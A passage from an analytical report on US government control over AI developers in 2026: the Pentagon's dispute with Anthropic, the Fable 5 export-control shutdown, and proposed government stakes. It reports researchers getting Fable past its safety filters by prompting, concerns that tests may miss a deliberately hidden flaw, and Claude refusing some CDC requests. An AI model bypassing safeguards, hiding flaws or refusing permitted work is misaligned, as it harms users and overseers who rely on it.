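Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition. Anthropic's lawyer had also argued that the law required Hegseth to look for less intrusive measures before using a label usually reserved for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer said the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs.

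| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | A broader range of risks, with no bad motive required |
| Outcome | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld 2–1 (25 September) |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October |

The majority's reasoning is understandable for military systems, where trusting the wrong supplier could lead to deaths, while excluding a good one mostly costs money. But if a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, the same reasoning could apply to any developer that had a dispute with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes this complaint in its request for a rehearing by the full court, arguing that the decision gives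 Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.

The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the wider federal ban and the boycott have no legal force.

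### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth's order of 9 January required any company that signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon to accept any lawful use. According to Hegseth, Anthropic's competitors had no objection. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as part of the deal, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was hardly impartial, having just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. A technical safeguard could in principle be stronger than Anthropic's terms, because it can block a request that a contract can only forbid. Its strength would depend on what it blocks and on whether the Pentagon could have it removed. The Northern District of California had no reason to examine either question.

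Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. Their employers still had a commercial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth used the companies' willingness to do so as an argument against Anthropic. Developers already compete on speed and price, and a large customer that insists on unrestricted use makes them compete on permissiveness too. This is a form of racing, at least where a restriction exists because the technology is not yet reliable.

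### Who should decide what the military may do

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outside party to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to letting a supplier the military depends on keep control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or cut its funding, but Amodei is unelected and could rewrite his company's terms whenever he liked. A different chief executive might refuse to help defend an ally, and people who cheered Anthropic's refusals would see the problem.

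The prohibitions are also difficult to apply in practice. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. No commander could depend on that during an attack. Even without such calls, officers would have to know where "mass" surveillance begins and how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous, and these definitions might differ between suppliers.

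The fear of a poisoned model also has some basis. METR doubted that even Anthropic's own methods would reveal a dangerous model, so the Pentagon's tests could well miss a deliberately hidden flaw. Lin answers that the same is true of other developers, which is a good reason not to single out Anthropic but does little to reassure anyone who has to rely on one of these models in a war.

On the other side, "lawful" is a weak limit when the law predates the technology. Suppose an agency may legally obtain a person's location records, purchases and public posts. Until recently it could not have employed enough analysts to combine such records for every American, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. An AI system could do the work cheaply without any change in the law. Congress could eventually forbid the practice, but by then the surveillance might have been running for years, perhaps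 in secret. A supplier that refuses in the meantime can force a public argument about a use legislators have never considered.

The objection to autonomous weapons is more like an engineer's warning. Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails, and we normally expect a manufacturer to say so if it considers its product unsafe for some purpose. Anthropic also asked for little. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

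One incident casts some doubt on this restraint. In a conversation with another contractor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. It is unclear what the concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael identified no attempt to interfere.

The argument from democracy is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but a much less convincing reason to punish the company that refused, because a government with other suppliers does not need that company's permission. If only one developer could provide an essential capability, its refusal would let a private executive overrule elected leaders, and compulsion under a law passed by Congress would be easier to defend. But a refusal would also do the most to prevent abuse in that case, because the government could not get the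 system from anyone else.

### How real the veto was

The prohibitions formally created a joint veto over two uses of Claude, because Anthropic and the Pentagon would both have had to agree to either use. But Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the military did with Claude, so the arrangement was closer to shared access, and the prohibitions depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. If the Pentagon had broken them in a classified programme, Anthropic might never have found out.

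Anthropic did have some power over future models. Claude models do not update themselves, so the Pentagon needs the company to deliver better ones, and the company can refuse. Without new deliveries, the Pentagon's version would soon fall behind. But withholding models takes time to have an effect, and it affects every use of Claude, good or bad.

Training a model to refuse certain tasks would give the company a more precise veto. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with partners and officials to resolve the problem. Such refusals work even when the company cannot see what its customer is doing. But a model that declines orders because of its maker's values is much of what the Pentagon says it fears. If the company and the Pentagon openly agreed on the refusals, and the Pentagon could test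 them before accepting a model, that would address part of this concern, but it would not meet Hegseth's demand for unrestricted access.

The state could punish a refusal. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the penalty was at least 20 times the most that the Pentagon agreement could bring in each year. A company that refuses a contract normally loses only that contract. Anthropic could afford a long legal fight and still sold shares in November, but a smaller supplier facing the same threat would probably have given in.

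The courts reduced the penalty considerably. Lin's first order, issued four weeks after the president's, preserved most of Anthropic's government business. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cyber security, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. The government was evidently reluctant to do without its best suppliers, even one that the president had promised never to deal with again.

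Still, rivals could replace Anthropic for the two uses it had refused. One supplier's refusal prevents a use only if every other capable supplier also refuses. If four developers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. In reality their decisions are linked, because each sees what happens to the others. Anthropic's punishment made further refusals less likely, though its victory in California may have made them somewhat more likely.

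Anthropic had a right to withhold its own work but no effective veto over what the American military did with AI. Its refusal may have delayed the two uses and made them more controversial. Delay and controversy give some protection against government misuse, and a little against the concentration of power that mass surveillance would bring.

Under full private control, the Pentagon would have been an ordinary customer. Anthropic would have lost only the contract, and other developers would have risked less by refusing the Pentagon's terms. The military would have had to accept whatever terms the market offered, which would be a serious weakness if all the best suppliers objected to something it urgently needed. That is fairly unlikely, because suppliers compete for its money.

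Under full state control, no private supplier could have refused the Pentagon. Officials would have decided on both uses and could also have decided which orders the model was trained to refuse. The military would not have had to worry about a hostile vendor or a sudden loss of service. But the decision might well have been secret, and a government laboratory could not have sued its own department. Its employees could have objected or resigned, but with far less money and legal protection than Anthropic had. Congress could still have banned either use, as it could under any of the three arrangements, and a ban would bind every supplier as well as the Pentagon.

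## Government influence over model release: the June 2026 order and Fable 5

The Pentagon dispute was about what a customer may do with a model. Who gets the model is a separate decision, and in the spring of 2026 American developers still made it alone. By July the federal government had a large say in it, although it had bought no shares and Congress had passed no law.

### A model held back from the public

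In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic supplied the model only to selected partners that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, Project Glasswing (WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026)).

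The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That slightly overstates the concession, since a company can hold a product back without accepting that officials should decide. But once a company says that only trusted organisations should have a model, a natural question is why the company should choose them.

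Early reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American government networks, was using Mythos did not make clear what for. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers placed there to adapt the model. The targets could include networks in China and Iran. As of early June, neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed this, and it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. Such use would be consistent with Anthropic's earlier terms for national security work, although the company had withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking skills.

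### What the June order provides

President Trump signed an executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Much of the order is about defending government computers, but Section 3 deals with model release.

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines only by their cyber capabilities. The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting other officials and using classified tests. A model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would apparently fall outside the definition.

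The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners that get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often described them as a period before public release. Release to partners may come much earlier. Mythos Preview reached partners about two months before Anthropic sold a related model to the public. On that schedule, the government could have a model for up to three months before ordinary customers do.

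The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for the framework, but the order does not say who tests a model during the 30 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has done much of the known testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that an intelligence agency leads the evaluation of commercial products. Companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, though they can refuse to hand over a model early (Breaking Defense, 2026).

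The tests are secret, and the framework must include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and use to protect what developers share. The order leaves the agencies to write those rules, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer rejecting any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

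### The restriction on Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with filters meant to block dangerous requests, and supplied Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the account of Amazon's warning from Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

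| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Company statement |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns senior officials about Fable | Press reports citing unnamed sources |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models and Anthropic switches them off | Company statement, confirmed by a US official |
| 26 June | Government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 | Company statement |
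| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Official letter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Company statement |

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, sells access to Claude. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its filters and led it to do cyber security work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic has confirmed that the government acted after learning of the researchers' report. Amazon's reason for running the tests is less clear. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, and Amazon would not discuss the matter.

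The Commerce Department acted through export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad but also treat giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), published by the marketing firm Digital Applied, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs an export licence. This fits the letter that ended the episode, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

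This was the first known use of export controls to withdraw an AI model already in wide public use. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable" and the deemed-export rule "just absurd", according to the law firm Steptoe.

Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the hours before the order. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be largely true if the 90-minute deadline came partway through a longer dispute.

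They also disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It called the weakness narrow and said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known. Anthropic's later tests showed that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and a free Chinese one, could find the same flaws. A group of security specialists also argued that the weakness was not unique to Fable, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

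Officials may have had another reason. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, but officials had some reason to act quickly on 12 June. Amazon had found the weakness within two days of release, even though American and British government testers, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. The model behind those safeguards was of a kind that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general sale. A pause of a few days to assess the extent of the problem would have been easy to defend, but it is much harder to see why it took 18 days to establish that weaker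 models could do the same things.

Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new filter, which it says stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Under further terms in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

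Anthropic went further and promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of another sudden shutdown could have hindered the company's planned share sale.

### OpenAI's turn

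While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 partners, and Altman told employees that officials were approving access one customer at a time (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

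Altman later said OpenAI had made changes during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Fortune (2026). Customers therefore can't tell whether the government found a dangerous fault or asked for something else.

OpenAI had formally agreed to a request, but its main rival had just lost its best product for refusing one. An official had also told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government before release. Companies could reasonably conclude that they were not really free to refuse the government early access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

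By the summer, the United States had something close to a joint veto over model release. The company could withhold a model, as Anthropic had with Mythos, and the government could block a release. When the government uses a model itself, early access is closer to shared access than to a joint veto, because agencies receive the model before anyone outside can see what they do with it.

### Proposals for settled rules

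OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to replace this improvisation with a statute, but they would give the government quite different powers.

On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would make CAISI a permanent institution and require it, once it had enough skilled staff, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

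The system would therefore rely mainly on publicity to restrain developers. Releasing a model after CAISI had publicly called it dangerous would be embarrassing and legally risky, but a developer close to losing a race might do it anyway. Because of the deadline, a government could also weaken the system by underfunding CAISI. In one respect the blueprint goes further than the June order, because it calls for periodic outside assessments of powerful models that companies use internally and of progress towards AI that improves itself. These assessments would give officials some warning if a company was keeping its best model to itself, the danger that worries Cotra.

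On 16 October, Politico published a confidential version of the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would also examine models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

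| | Practice in June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | By government, formally voluntary | By government, compulsory | By independent evaluators |
| Power to stop a release | Commerce Department | Developer only | Federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Reasons | Given privately, if at all | Published | Argued before a judge |

Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would owe no deference to the department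 or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules, which is a serious flaw in a law about a technology that changes every few months. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

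Requiring a court's agreement reverses the joint veto, because two parties must agree to stop a model rather than to release it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous and Commerce would try to block 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Acting alone, it would block 4 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. If a court then upheld 70% of the justified blocks and 20% of the mistaken ones, 2.8 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones would remain blocked.

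The court would prevent 7.6 mistaken blocks of harmless models but let through 1.2 additional dangerous ones, so it is worth having only if a dangerous release does less than about 6.3 times as much harm as a mistaken block. If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage, the bill's threshold, a mistaken block would have to cost more than about $160 million. That is plausible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If the model would cause $100 billion in damage, a mistaken block would have to cost more than about $16 billion. Using the same demanding procedure in both cases makes little sense. A better law would let officials stop a model for a few days on weaker evidence if the possible harm was very large.

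The calculation changes if officials sometimes block models to punish companies. If Commerce blocked 30% of harmless models, the court would be worth having up to a ratio of 19. Anthropic had just been through the Fable episode and was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, which helps explain why it wanted a judge involved. Its critics complain that a law designed around Anthropic's fear of unfair treatment would also protect a reckless developer.

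Neither proposal would have allowed the action of 12 June. Under OpenAI's blueprint, Fable would have stayed on sale while CAISI's findings became public. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would almost certainly have lost in court unless it had much stronger evidence than it gave the company.

### Secret evidence and early access

The state can bring information to these decisions that companies lack. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign group is already exploiting a weakness, or that a kind of flaw a model finds easily is common in military systems. OpenAI's blueprint lists access to classified intelligence among the government's unique capabilities. The government also has good reason to keep the tests secret, because publishing them would show attackers what it fears and help developers prepare their models to pass.

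But the White House has also kept the procedure secret. Officials said they had finished the framework by the August deadline, but they showed it only to selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting about the draft on 4 August. McGuire objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Small developers that have not seen the framework will find it much harder to prepare for a review than larger rivals that have.

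Secrecy also makes favouritism almost impossible to prove or rule out. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when it withdrew Fable, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether it acted out of hostility to the company or extreme caution about security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later supports him somewhat, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the government. Yet OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after it, and outsiders can't tell whether the difference reflects the risks, the timing or the companies' standing in Washington.

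The effect on misuse is mixed. Government testing may find weaknesses that a hurried company misses, and Anthropic's filters became stricter. But withdrawing a model also takes it from people who defend computer networks, while attackers can use slightly weaker models from elsewhere. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might become less open with the government if they could lose a product by being candid.

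A compulsory test of fixed length would help cautious companies in a race, because their rivals would have to wait too. An informal test gives a company less assurance that its rivals will wait. Controls on release don't slow training, and a developer can still use an unreleased model for its own research. The shutdown also gave other countries a reason to enter the race. After European hospitals and companies lost Fable overnight, European politicians called for AI that the US government could not switch off.

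Early access raises a different problem from the power to block. During the 30 days, a government might use a new model to find flaws in foreign networks, or in its own citizens' phones, before anyone else could find and repair them. The order calls for rules on use, but the public can't read them, and the order's text doesn't limit agencies to testing. Even a short head start could matter, because an intruder who gets into a network in the first month may still be there a year later.

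The NSA's position makes this worse because it decides which models are covered, which influences what the government sees early, and it reportedly also uses such models in attacks. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it promoted the industry it regulated, and Congress eventually split it up. A similar separation here would let CAISI or another civilian body hold models for testing. The NSA would advise on threats but could not use the models in operations before release. Independent inspectors with security clearances could check the evidence for blocking a model and the logs of how agencies had used it, without making either public.

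## Government shares in AI companies

By the summer of 2026 the US government could delay an AI model without owning any part of its developer, but President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both wanted it to own shares as well. On 5 June Trump told reporters that his administration might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Five days later he promised to discuss the idea with the industry's top "12 or 15 executives" and predicted that the public would "become very rich", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Trump had voluntary deals in mind, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, while Sanders wanted a law requiring the companies to hand over half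 their stock.

### What a shareholder can do

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on a company's profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings, but a company can issue the two separately. Non-voting shares carry only the claim on profits. Votes matter mostly in large holdings, since other shareholders can easily outvote someone with 5%. A seat on the board lets its holder see confidential plans and help choose the chief executive. A golden share lets its holder veto a list of decisions, however small the holding. The Trump administration took a golden share in US Steel as part of approving the company's merger with Nippon Steel of Japan. The American Action Forum, in *AI*, counts that deal as the first of the administration's many stakes in private companies.

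| Holding | Can it stop a risky project? | Does the holder lose money if the project stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | No | Yes |
| Voting shares | Only with enough votes | Yes |
| Board seat | Only with enough allies on the board | No, unless the holder also owns shares |
| Golden share | Yes, if the project is on the list | Hardly, if the holding is tiny |

A government can also take a financial interest without buying shares. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists loans, partnerships and revenue sharing among the methods federal agencies already use. A government that lends to a company mainly wants it to survive, while one that receives part of its revenue has a reason to want more sales.

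### Three designs

| | Intel, 2025 | OpenAI's reported offer, 2026 | Sanders's bill, S. 4825, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | 9.9%, with rights to about 5% more | 5% | 50% |
| Companies | Intel | OpenAI, which suggested that rivals do the same | AI companies with annual receipts above $200 million |
| Value | About $11 billion, by Trump's estimate | About $42.6 billion, at an $852 billion valuation | About $7 trillion in all, by Sanders's estimate |
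| Payment | Grants that Intel had already won | None | None; a tax that companies pay in new shares |
| Votes | With the board, with three exceptions | Not disclosed | Full, cast by seven commissioners |
| Board seats | None | Not disclosed | As many as the shares can win |
| Latest status | In force; court hearing due on 10 December 2026 | Early talks in July, with no details published | Introduced on 18 June; unlikely to pass |

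The chipmaker Intel had won $8.9 billion in federal grants, most of them under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to release the money in return for stock. Intel (2025) described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat or right to information. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), an investor filing, adds that the government must vote as the board recommends, except on proposals that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government.

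The same filing describes warrants that let the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business (making chips for other companies) falls below 51%. If Intel's shares were trading at $80, selling the foundry would cost the other shareholders roughly $14 billion. The warrants therefore make a sale very expensive without giving the government a veto. An agreement with an AI developer could impose a similar penalty for dropping a safety commitment.

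Documents from a shareholder's lawsuit show how the government got these terms. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026). The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won improvements, including immediate release of the grants. Most of the government's power over Intel clearly came from its position as the government rather than from its shares. Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign earlier that month, before the government owned any shares.

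Ownership did change how officials treated Intel. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and others to urge them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's share price rose several-fold, but by Mallaby's account the company also cut about 15% of its workforce. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) had complained at the outset that the deal contained no conditions to protect workers.

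**OpenAI.** On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had suggested that other American developers give similar stakes. The report came a week after officials had prompted OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026)). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and said Sam Altman's reason was to share the benefits of AI with the public. Mallaby suspects a more commercial motive. He thinks OpenAI's finances are weak and that a government stake would signal to investors that federal contracts were coming. Patterson doubts that OpenAI is struggling.

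Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would create a public fund holding half of every class of share in each large AI company. The bill covers chips, data centres and robotics as well as models, and a conglomerate such as Google would have to split off its AI business first. A company with 100 million shares would issue 100 million new ones to the fund. The existing shares would remain in private hands but carry half their previous portion of the profits and votes, so a founder who controlled 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

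The president would appoint the fund's seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Each would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Half the votes would let the fund block anything that shareholders decide by majority, because a tied vote fails. The private shareholders could block the fund's proposals in the same way, but only if they all voted against it. Thousands of shareholders rarely all vote the same way, so in practice the fund would have close to outright control.

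The bill would also make raising money by selling shares more expensive. Whenever a company issued more shares, even to pay its staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. Half of whatever the data centre adds to the company's value goes to the fund, which contributed nothing, so the existing private shareholders gain only if the data centre adds more than $20 billion. If the company borrows the $10 billion instead, the fund and the private shareholders share the cost, and the data centre has to add only $10 billion. Companies would probably borrow more and build less. That would slow the race among American developers somewhat, but it wouldn't slow Chinese developers.

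### The legal position

The three designs raise different legal questions. The Intel case is about whether officials may make the government part-owner of a company without specific permission from Congress. Shareholder Richard Paisner sued in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). In *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), Laura Taylor-Kale, a former assistant secretary of defence, calls the government's position weak and writes that Congress has given only a handful of agencies the power to hold shares. For the rest of its roughly 30 deals, the administration relies on laws that earlier governments used for grants and loans.

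A gift of shares from OpenAI would avoid the question of coercion, at least formally, but the American Action Forum argues that Congress would still have to create a fund and decide which agency could hold them.

S. 4825 would provide that authority, which raises the question of whether Congress itself may take half a company. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. Their most obvious argument would be that it violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. The bill calls the transfer a tax, and Congress has wide power to tax, but taxes normally take money and leave owners in charge of what remains. A court may never have to decide, because the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax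 on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

### Shareholder and regulator

Suppose a regulator is considering a safety delay that would reduce a developer's value by $50 billion. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $2.5 billion, and one with 50% would lose $25 billion. If the government weighs its own losses equally with harm to the public, it will order the delay only if it expects to prevent harm greater than its loss. The larger holding makes it much easier for the government to force a delay from inside the company, but the delay must then prevent ten times as much harm to outweigh the government's loss.

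Private owners have even less reason to agree to the delay, because they bear the whole $50 billion loss between them and would accept it only if the delay saved them that much, for instance in lawsuits. A shareholder who also cares about the public should therefore make a company more careful, even if that shareholder wants dividends. But a regulator who owns shares will be less strict than one who doesn't. The overall effect depends on whether the public would otherwise have had an impartial regulator. American AI companies faced only informal, secret reviews in 2026, so there was less impartiality to lose than critics of public ownership sometimes assume.

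The government already has a financial interest in AI companies through tax. If a company that pays the full federal rate of 21% loses $50 billion in value after tax, it has lost about $63 billion before tax, of which about $13 billion would have gone to the Treasury. That is more than five times what a 5% shareholder would lose. But tax revenue arrives slowly, and few politicians boast about one company's payments. By contrast, Trump publicly valued the Intel shares on the day of the deal, and said the following June that he "should be a stockbroker". According to *不要以为这是谈判* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of WIRED's reporting, a former Commerce official told the magazine that the department had stopped caring about jobs or competitiveness and now mainly asked companies whether they would pay the government back in cash.

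It also matters which companies the government owns. If $40 billion of the $50 billion moves to rivals because customers switch, a fund that owns half of every developer would lose $25 billion on one company and gain $20 billion on the others, for a net loss of only $5 billion. A government that owns 5% of OpenAI alone would lose the full $2.5 billion from delaying OpenAI. It would gain $1 billion from delaying Anthropic if $20 billion of Anthropic's lost value went to OpenAI. OpenAI's suggestion that every developer give the same stake would remove most of this bias.

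Equal stakes would not help if every developer had to slow down at once, because no American rival would gain and the fund would bear half of the industry's loss. That could make the government reluctant to agree to a general pause or an international limit on training.

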